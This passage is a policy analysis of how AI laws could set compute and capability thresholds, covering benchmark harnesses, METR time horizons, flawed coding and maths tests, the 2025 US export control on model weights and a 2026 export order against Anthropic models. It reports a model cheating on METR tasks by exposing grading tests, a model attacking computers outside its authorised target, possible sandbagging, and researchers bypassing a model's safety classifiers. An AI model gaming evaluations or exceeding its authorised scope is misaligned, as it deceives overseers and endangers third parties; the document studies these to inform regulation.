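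The May 2024 version of SB 1047 covered models with performance similar to that of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. If Congress enacted that test, an agency would want to announce each year how much compute that performance currently requires. Unless the statute expressly allowed this, a developer could challenge the figure, and the court would owe the agency no deference. Congress can prevent this by explicitly telling the agency to define the term and update the definition, which *Loper Bright* still permits.

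Congress's instructions to the agency can also be too narrow or too broad. An agency that can change only the compute figure can't respond to a breakthrough that makes compute a poor measure. But if Congress lets the agency use any technical conditions it likes, a developer can challenge its rules under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress for agency decisions of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives the hypothetical example of an agency that has licensed models by compute for ten years and then adds a capability test to catch a new kind of system that needs little compute. A sceptical court might rule that Congress had never clearly authorised licensing on that basis. Congress could reduce the risk by naming the dangerous abilities in the statute and expressly allowing the agency to change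 both the compute figure and the tests for those abilities.

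## Why one model can fall on both sides of a capability threshold

A capability threshold avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold because it covers a dangerous ability however little computing went into it. But applying one requires a measurement, and the result depends on the tester's choices as well as on the model. In 2026, published test results for two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra, varied so widely that one legal threshold could have both cleared and barred the same model.

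### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach the goal. People can solve every game, and a model's score depends on how few moves it needs compared with them.

A model can't play without a harness, a program that sends it each screen, carries its moves back to the game and controls how much it can remember. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter harness. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long sessions to fit in its memory.

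The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. Across six reasoning-effort settings, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and reasoning switched off than with the Standard harness at maximum effort.

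OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained the cause in July, using GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while its output fell to about a sixth. OpenAI stood to benefit from a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its explanation.

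Suppose a law forbade publishing the weights of any model that scores above 80 per cent on ARC Prize's puzzle games. OpenAI could publish Astra's weights if the regulator used the Standard harness, but not if it used the Provider Adapter. Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. Skill at puzzle games isn't dangerous in itself, but scores on a hacking test would depend on the harness in the same way.

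For an absolute threshold on published weights, a model's higher score is more relevant, because anyone who downloads the weights can write any harness and has no reason to choose a poor one. A relative threshold requires testing every model with the same harness. TNW reports that many news stories, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with that harness.

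### How to score a model that cheats

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, gives a model more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It then calculates the model's "time horizon", which is the time a person would need for a task that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that the time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running.

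When METR (2026) tested Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with its usual harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one case, Sol hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer.

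METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (a range that allows for chance in the results) of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours. The interval for that result was 13 to 11,400 hours, because leaving out the attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three results a robust measurement.

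Sol would be within a legal limit of 24 hours under METR's usual method, but over it under the other two. The right method depends on the purpose of the rule. An employer who wants honest work should count cheating as failure. A regulator worried about hacking has less reason to, since finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment is close to hacking. Without a shortcut, Sol might also have solved some of the tasks it cheated on. But counting every shortcut as a success would credit Sol with days of programming that it never did.

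Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the required success rate. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's published data, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as completing tasks that take humans about 12 hours with a 50 per cent success rate, but only tasks of about 70 minutes with 80 per cent. The 80 per cent figure suits a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised. An attacker can often tolerate failures and try again, so a regulator concerned with misuse should look at the 50 per cent figure.

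METR's time-horizon estimates can also change while the model stays the same. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent, and its estimates for two versions of the older GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent. A limit that legislators had set in hours under the old tasks would have meant something different under the new ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that the organisation has limited capacity and may measure a model long after its release, or never.

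### Faulty and exhausted tests

Other thresholds would depend on mistakes in the test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems that companies long used to advertise their models' coding ability. A model has to repair a piece of software, and a program checks the repair with tests the model hasn't seen. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers examined 138 problems that an earlier OpenAI model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Some tests rejected correct repairs, for example because they didn't use a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for features that the description left out.

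About 82 of the 500 problems were therefore nearly or completely impossible to solve without having seen the answers, so a model that hadn't seen them could score at most roughly 84 per cent. The best models had reached 80.9 per cent. OpenAI also found that leading models from three companies could reproduce some of the problems or their official solutions from memory, because the material was online and had entered their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A legal threshold of 90 per cent would have caught mainly models that had memorised answers, and missed a model that was excellent at programming but hadn't memorised them.

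OpenAI stopped reporting the scores in February 2026 and recommended a harder test, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after an audit suggested that about 30 per cent of the new test's tasks were broken too. Some of the grading tests were too strict, and others were so lax that incomplete repairs passed, so the errors could raise or lower a score. Leading models' scores on the public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. A threshold of 50 per cent would have covered none of the leading models at the start of that period and the best of them by the end. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations like these inform its decisions about whether a model is safe to deploy.

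Mathematics tests have similar problems, even when experts write the questions and keep most of them private. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the test's questions. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share at 42 per cent when the group released a corrected version on 12 June. In Tier 4, the hardest part, Epoch corrected 12 questions and removed seven, leaving 43.

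*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's repost of Epoch's announcements, reports that the corrections raised scores across the board but left the ranking of models broadly similar. This favours relative thresholds, because faulty questions lower every model's score to some extent, and a ranking can remain useful despite errors that make a fixed score meaningless.

By September the corrected Tier 4 was nearly exhausted as well. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on it, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on an Italian technology site. The article lists this among the results that OpenAI presents as saturated, meaning too close to the maximum for the test to measure further improvement. Once several models reach that point, officials can't use the test to tell which is most capable. Yet when Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI systems 68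 problems that mathematicians had not solved, Astra scored 3 per cent. A law aimed at models with "advanced mathematical ability" would cover Astra or exempt it depending on which test the agency adopted.

### What later users can get out of a model

Having to wait until training ends to measure a capability causes problems, even under a rule that covers only publication. A company that plans to earn money from an open release must spend its training budget before it can know whether the release will be lawful. Someone could also steal the finished weights during the months of testing.

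A greater difficulty is that testers have a few weeks and a fixed set of tools to draw out a model's full ability, while downloaders have years. AI researchers call this work elicitation, and it includes better prompts, better harnesses, additional tools and further training. In Epoch AI's pooled runs on FrontierMath, adding a tool helped far more than repeating the test. 32 attempts by GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved, while ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 that no other system had.

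A test result is closer to a lower bound on a model's ability than an upper bound. The score can be too high if the model memorised the answers or cheated, but a low score doesn't show that the model lacks the ability. METR also saw Sol reason about the evaluation it was in. METR did not report that Sol performed below its ability, but a future model that recognised a test might.

The wording of President Biden's 2023 order addressed part of this problem. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the order covered models that showed dangerous abilities or that someone could easily modify to show them, even if the developer had added safeguards. This is the right approach for published weights, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

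The same reasoning limits the value of tests of good behaviour. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would attack computers outside the authorised target. Sol did so in 48 per cent of cases without its production safeguards, and Astra in none. That improvement matters to OpenAI's customers, but would matter much less if the weights were public.

### General ability and specific dangers

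Legislators worry about particular harms, but most rankings measure general performance. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. In September 2026, Epoch's *AI in math* reported general index scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 scored 167 and Astra scored 164. A ban on "the most capable model" would therefore apply to Astra if it used the general index and to Fable 5.1 if it used the software engineering score.

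These differences can last for years. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude models had done better at software than their general scores suggested. If breaking into networks depends more on software skill than on mathematics, a general index would understate the danger from such models. A software score would be a better but still imperfect guide, because writing software and attacking it are different skills.

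Testing a dangerous ability directly removes some guesswork. ExploitBench, for example, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI reported that Astra, without its production safeguards, scored 100 per cent, compared with 78.5 per cent for Sol. On ExploitGym, a second test of the same skill, Astra scored 42.4 per cent. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the older flaws in training, so it built a new version from flaws dated June to August 2026. Astra's score fell to 39 per cent, according to noze. Memorisation probably explains some of the drop, but the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit. Direct tests of dangerous abilities therefore need to be replaced regularly, as programming tests do.

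### The thresholds developers set for themselves

AI companies already make these judgements under their own rules. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines High and Critical levels of ability in dangerous fields, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treated Sol and two cheaper, less capable relatives, Terra and Luna, as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. None of the three reached High in self-improvement. A rule that restricted only the top model of each family would have missed Terra and Luna, though OpenAI thought both needed safeguards against the same dangers.

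In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, and on 1 September it designated Astra as Critical. A rule that restricts a model only after someone has demonstrated the danger would have left Astra unrestricted in August, while a rule that restricts a model until someone has ruled out the danger would have applied from OpenAI's first statement. OpenAI could still offer Astra to customers with monitoring and refusals in place, which releasing the weights openly would not have allowed.

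OpenAI made both judgements about Astra itself. Outside testers can check such judgements, but METR's work on Sol illustrates how much they may depend on the developer. METR set aside its own measurement as unreliable and relied instead on the long-term trend in AI abilities and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. It concluded that Sol did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's text before publication, and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that drew on confidential information. The review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight that the public could rely on.

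Epoch discloses that OpenAI funded its FrontierMath test and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Each developer also chooses its own threshold, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, as Özcan and colleagues observe. The cautious company then loses customers, and the dangerous ability becomes available anyway.

A legal ban would also change what developers want from a test. Today they compete for high scores, and OpenAI's July article recommended settings that raised its own. If a high score barred a company from publishing a model's weights, the company would have reason to prefer the harness that discards the model's reasoning. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A regulator would therefore need to choose the harness,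 or let independent testers try several and use the highest score.

### Writing a threshold for uncertain measurements

A lawmaker can specify in the rule how to treat the uncertainty. The table applies three versions of a 24-hour limit to METR's results. The lenient version bars a model only if its whole confidence interval lies above the limit, while the cautious version bars it if any part of the interval does.

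| Measurement | Best estimate | Interval | Best estimate decides | Lenient version | Cautious version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.7 hours | 1.25 to 5.8 hours | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours | Cleared | Cleared | Barred |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Cleared | Cleared | Barred |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Barred | Cleared | Barred |

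With either margin, the result for Sol is the same whether METR counts cheating as failure or excludes it. Lawmakers must still decide which mistake they prefer. The cautious version bars Opus 4.6, whose best estimate is half the limit, and the lenient version clears a model whose best estimate is almost three times the limit. Margins work best for models far from the threshold. Every version of the rule would clear GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example. METR reported an interval of 75 to 350 minutes for this older OpenAI model and judged it a low-risk improvement on its predecessors.

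Using several tests reduces the damage that one faulty test can do, but the error rate depends on how the law combines them. Suppose an agency uses five independent tests, each of which wrongly flags a harmless model 10 per cent of the time. If one flag is enough for a ban, the agency will bar about 41 per cent of harmless models. If it requires all five flags, and each test catches a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time, it will miss about 41 per cent of dangerous models. A sensible compromise is to have people examine any model that gets at least one flag, and to ban it only if they confirm the danger.

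The tests' errors also have to be independent. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro both took their tasks from the history of existing software projects and had grading tests that rejected correct work. An agency that relied on both would have repeated much of the same error. A newly written test and a supervised attack on a realistic network would add more than a second set of old programming problems.

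When the evidence is unclear, the outcome depends on who carries the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues would allow an open release only with credible evidence that the developer can effectively reduce the risks. Under that standard, a developer with results like Sol's would have to wait for a better measurement. The wait is reasonable because the release can't be undone, but it would be unreasonable to make the developer prove that no user could ever find a dangerous ability, since no finite set of tests can prove that. The law would have to specify how much testing is enough, and American courts might still require the government to justify blocking a release.

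Tests of named dangers are a better basis for such a rule than general rankings. Under such tests, a developer could still publish a model that excels at mathematics but can't attack a network, but not a cheap model that can. If the statute names the ability and the agency chooses the tests, the agency should announce the test harness, the margin and how it will treat cheating before testing begins. Otherwise an official could see results as far apart as 11 and 270 hours and then choose among them.

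## The American export control on model weights of January 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 named the abilities that worried the government, but officials had no agreed tests for them, so the order also set a temporary compute threshold. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters, works in many settings and learns from broad data, usually by predicting hidden parts of that data. It must also perform well at tasks that seriously endanger security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

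The wording about danger is broad enough to cover many models, but the size requirement excludes small ones, however dangerous. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released after the order, has only 8 billion parameters. It beat the older Llama 2 70B on several benchmarks, according to NTIA's *Recommendations*, the policy chapter of the agency's July 2024 report. Some biological design tools have only a few hundred million parameters.

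The order directed the Commerce Department to set better technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They had to tell the government how they protected the weights and what their safety tests found, but they didn't need permission to publish. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

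### NTIA's advice to monitor first

The order also asked for a study of open weights, which became NTIA's report. NTIA recommended monitoring the risks while keeping the option to restrict weights later. It also considered two other policies: restricting the weights of some models, and accepting or promoting openness.

NTIA would consider intervening once the marginal risks of open weights substantially outweighed the marginal benefits. In July 2024 it found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It thought a ban would make the missing evidence harder to collect, because outside researchers learn about open models by working with them. A ban could also drive talent and investment abroad, and it would leave the risk in place if other countries kept publishing comparable models. For some dangers, NTIA preferred to intervene at a later stage, such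 as by controlling the physical materials needed to make weapons.

Waiting for evidence is risky when nobody can undo a release. NTIA proposed using closed models as an early warning, since new abilities had tended to appear in them first. It called the time before open models catch up the "policymaking runway". If a closed model learned to design toxins in January and an open model matched it in October, the government would have nine months to act, which is less time than many American regulations take. NTIA wanted officials to prepare in advance by giving each risk an indicator, a threshold and a set of possible responses. But it admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of these risks or respond to them effectively, and until it could, monitoring first would in practice have meant accepting openness.

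### Which weights needed a licence

Less than six months later, another Commerce agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued an export control on the weights of closed models only. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office. Most of the rule concerned AI chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the list of controlled exports. This entry covered the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. Companies had until 15 May to comply.

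The entry required a licence to send such weights from the United States to any other country, from one foreign country to another, or to a new holder within a foreign country. For most destinations, officials would presume that the licence should be refused. The main exception was for companies headquartered in the United States or 18 allied places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan. If they met security conditions, they could hold the weights almost anywhere except Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China.

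An American developer could therefore keep its model in its own data centre in Brazil, but it would need a licence to give the weights to a Brazilian company and would probably be refused one. Brazilians could still use the model through an app or programming interface, because the rule added no restrictions on such access. The control also applied to weights that foreign companies had trained abroad on advanced chips subject to American export rules.

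The Bureau of Industry and Security chose to control weights because a model's architecture and supporting code are often public or easy to reconstruct, while training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips. Its default was to refuse export licences, because a single leak could give a terrorist organisation permanent use of a model, and nobody could reliably stop further copies. Officials called compute a reasonable proxy for performance and said they would consider better measures as these became available.

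The Bureau set the threshold at 10^26, where a control might still work. Companies already stored the weights of smaller models around the world, and foreign developers offered similar models, so controlling them would have had little effect. The Bureau acknowledged that some models below the threshold had already shown worrying abilities, and it expected the next generation to lower the barriers to dangerous activities significantly.

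### Counting compute and modified models

The entry counted all training operations, including later fine-tuning, but not collecting and selecting data. It derived the six-times formula for training compute from a simple one-layer network. As an example passes through the network, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find how each weight should change takes four more operations, which makes six in all.

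The Bureau's rule also covered teacher models, which California's definition leaves out. If more than 10 per cent of a model's training used unpublished data from a single other model (the teacher), the developer had to count the compute used to generate that data towards the model's total. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count the compute used to train the teacher as well.

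Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^25 operations, and 30 per cent of them use unpublished text from one closed teacher. Training the teacher took 7 × 10^25 operations, and generating the text took another 10^24. The total is 1.11 × 10^26, so the new model needs a licence. With an open-weight teacher of the same size, the total would be 4.1 × 10^25. A developer with several closed teachers had to add only the largest one's training compute. The provision would have been hard to apply to a company that secretly distilled a rival's model, since the company would seldom know how much compute the rival had used.

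Anyone could also train a published model further and keep the result closed without the export control applying to it, if the additional training stayed within a limit. The entry set this limit at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the compute needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. The explanatory preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25. The entry's figure is probably the intended one because it is a quarter of 10^26, and the regulation's text would normally prevail over the preamble.

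### How an open release could free closed models

A second exclusion made the entry's threshold depend partly on the most powerful open-weight model. According to the preamble, a closed model less powerful than that one would need no licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that nobody would bother to divert the weights of a weaker model when they could download a stronger one.

The regulation itself used a different test. Officials would identify the most advanced published model, as measured by a combination of widely used benchmarks, and estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. Any closed model trained with fewer operations than that was exempt from the control, regardless of its own ability.

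Suppose American companies have built Birch, Cedar, Dogwood and Elm, four of the invented models from the first section, and keep their weights closed. All four took more than 10^26 operations to train, so all need licences. A foreign company then publishes Larch, which scores 70 on the combined benchmarks. Officials estimate that the best published methods would need 5 × 10^26 operations to reach that score. They use this estimate even if Larch's developer needed far fewer operations because of secret techniques.

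| Closed model | Training compute (FLOP) | Benchmark score | After Larch, under the regulation | After Larch, under the preamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | 1.5 × 10^26 | 60 | Free | Free |
| Cedar | 3 × 10^26 | 74 | Free | Licence needed |
| Dogwood | 8 × 10^26 | 68 | Licence needed | Free |
| Elm | 2 × 10^27 | 85 | Licence needed | Licence needed |

One foreign release lifts the control on two of the four American models, although no American official has judged either of them safe. Cedar is no longer controlled, even though its developer's secret, efficient methods made it better than Larch. Dogwood is still controlled, even though anyone can download a better model. Cases like Cedar were likely, since the Bureau itself believed that closed developers had secret methods for getting more capable models from the same compute.

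Larch would also raise the limit for modified models. A company could add 1.25 × 10^26 operations of training to Larch, a quarter of its 5 × 10^26, and export the closed result without a licence, even though the additional training alone would exceed the original threshold for a whole model.

The Bureau's argument about theft has the same weakness as the security exemption in the EU's Code of Practice. If Birch's weights contained more information than Larch's about making a virus, a terrorist would still want them after the control on them had lapsed.

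To give exporters certainty, the regulation provided that the estimated compute should not fall when training methods improved. Otherwise a company might lawfully export Cedar's weights and find a year later that a newly published method had put Cedar back under control. But like any other compute threshold, a fixed figure becomes outdated as training methods improve. If compute needs fall threefold a year, then after two years a model that would originally have needed 4.5 × 10^27 operations could fall outside the control, even if nobody had published anything better than Larch.

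The release would not have been fully automatic either. The developers of Birch and Cedar could classify their own models only if they relied on guidance from the Bureau or a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Otherwise they had to ask the Bureau for a decision.

The Bureau also used a moving limit for chips. It let some approved data-centre companies install computing power up to a level about 12 months behind what it thought the most advanced models would require, and it raised that level eightfold between early 2025 and 2027. Officials wanted both limits to give them time to understand each generation of models and develop protections before the weights spread.

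### Why published weights were exempt

The entry excluded published weights of any size, just as American export rules generally exclude published technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security also concluded that "for now" the economic and social benefits of open publication outweighed the risks. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. Small research groups could use open models to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and small companies had used them to build many of the leading translation applications. Governments could also examine the models for dangers.

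The rule controlled weights that their owners already kept secret and did not cover weights that anyone could download. Critics could object to this, but they would be only partly right, because in January 2025 a thief who wanted the strongest available model had good reason to steal a closed one. The Bureau had also provided for closed models to leave the control as open ones caught up, even if its compute test was clumsy.

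The objection is stronger against the exemption's unlimited scope. The Bureau knew of no open models above 10^26 operations, so all the benefits it listed came from models below that level. But the exemption would also have applied to an untested model trained with 10^27 operations. Its developer might be refused permission to send the weights to one company in Brazil, yet could publish them to the whole world. The Bureau's fear that one leak would give terrorists permanent access applies even more to publication, which gives everyone access immediately.

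The exemption gave some foreign developers a small incentive to publish their weights. An Indian company that trained a closed model above the threshold on controlled chips would need an American licence to send the weights to Singapore, but it could post them online without one. Few companies would give away an expensive model to avoid a licence application, so the incentive would have mattered mainly to those already undecided about publishing.

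In reply, the government promised to keep monitoring open models, as NTIA had advised. Officials expected to see any danger in closed models early enough to change the rule. That was reasonable in January 2025, when open models were behind and none was known to be above the threshold. But nothing required officials to act if the gap narrowed. NTIA had recommended thresholds at which the government would consider intervening. The export rule set none for open weights, and its only built-in response to a stronger open release was to lift controls on closed models.

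### The rescission and what remains

The Trump administration abandoned the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. These reasons fit the chip limits much better than the control on weights. The announcement did not discuss whether closed weights needed protection or whether open ones deserved their exemption. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule, and the Bureau promised a replacement.

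The Bureau had not repealed the rule. It said in one version of its press release that it had "announced" a rescission and in another that it had "initiated" one. A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the matter in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The Commerce Department explained that it had only begun the rescission process and that the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations. GAO decided that the promise not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, because it suspended duties for everyone affected. Under the Congressional Review Act, the department had to submit the promise to both houses of Congress before it could take effect.

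The law firm Pillsbury concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that no valid action had excused companies from complying. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reported that the Bureau planned to formally repeal the rule by the end of September 2026. Until the repeal, a developer that sent closed weights above the threshold to a Brazilian company without a licence would be breaking a rule that the government had said it would not enforce. Older export controls, including those on advanced chips for Chinese companies, still applied.

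A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips may be able to rent them from an American cloud provider, train a model and transfer the weights to China. The AI Diffusion Rule treated some of these rentals as likely to end in an unlicensed export of weights, which discouraged providers from offering them. According to National Law Review, the rule's rescission apparently reopened this route.

The rule exempted open weights, and they remained exempt after it ended. The Commerce Department next used export law against AI models in June 2026. It again targeted closed models, but this time it claimed that merely giving someone access to a model was an export, an approach Mayer Brown (2026) called novel.

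## The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but separate AI programs called classifiers checked each conversation and blocked requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public version.

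Three days after the release, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to either model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

### From release to restoration

The dispute began with a report from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

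Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with the company told Fortune (2026) that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had not previously mentioned a national security threat. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a different account from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, who said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or pull the model and that Anthropic had refused.

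The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June. "Until further notice", Lutnick wrote, the company needed a licence to export or transfer the models to any country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

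The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone that evening, including the Americans who were still allowed to use them under the order. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

On Sunday, 14 June, more than a hundred security and technology executives asked the government to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. They argued that programmers and security teams needed the models to find and fix flaws. Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department the next day, and the talks continued for two weeks.

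The government restored access in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 listed American institutions, but Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* noted that he did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, came back first because the government could choose its users by name. On 30 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after imposing it, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to the public on 1 July.

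By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised to give officials earlier access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to report any serious bypass quickly.

The two sides never agreed in public about how dangerous the bypass was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration attack. If those tests are right, the bypass added almost no risk beyond what other models already posed.

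But the tests were Anthropic's own, and the government didn't publish its evidence. Officials also had some reason to worry about more than the reported flaws, because only safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws, and a wider bypass of the safeguards could have given the public those abilities. Anthropic answered that nobody had found such a bypass.

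### Whether answering a prompt is an export

American export rules developed around goods, software and technical information that cross a border. AI companies keep their models at home and sell access to them worldwide, often through other firms that build products on them. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that officials and companies therefore struggle to say what counts as an export.

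Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company confidentially that a certain export now needs a licence. The Bureau doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments first. It had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

The letter cited two legal authorities. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export-control expert said the department had never used that power, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The other was a regulation on exports for military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that regulation an odd basis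 for an order against all foreigners, and notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

The government can use either authority only if there is an export to control. Sending controlled technology out of the country is an export, and so is a "deemed export", which takes place inside the United States. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a French engineer who is neither an American citizen nor a permanent resident, the regulations treat this as an export to France, provided the technology is "released" to the engineer. In 2016 the Bureau explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that theoretical or potential access is not a release.

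People who use Fable 5 send questions over the internet and get answers, but they never see the model's weights, architecture or source code. The Bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing, in which customers run programs on another company's machines, as a service outside its regulations. Harvard Law Review therefore argues that calling an answer a release of the model is a considerable stretch. If an answer isn't a release, the department had no authority to cut off access for foreigners living in the United States.

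The department could reply that access lets rivals distil the model, gradually leaking the technology. Anthropic has often accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of doing this. But the department's rules on deemed exports exclude object code, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct source code from it. Distillation may well be easier than that reconstruction, but the argument applies much better to a company that sends millions of questions than to a lawyer who wants help with a contract.

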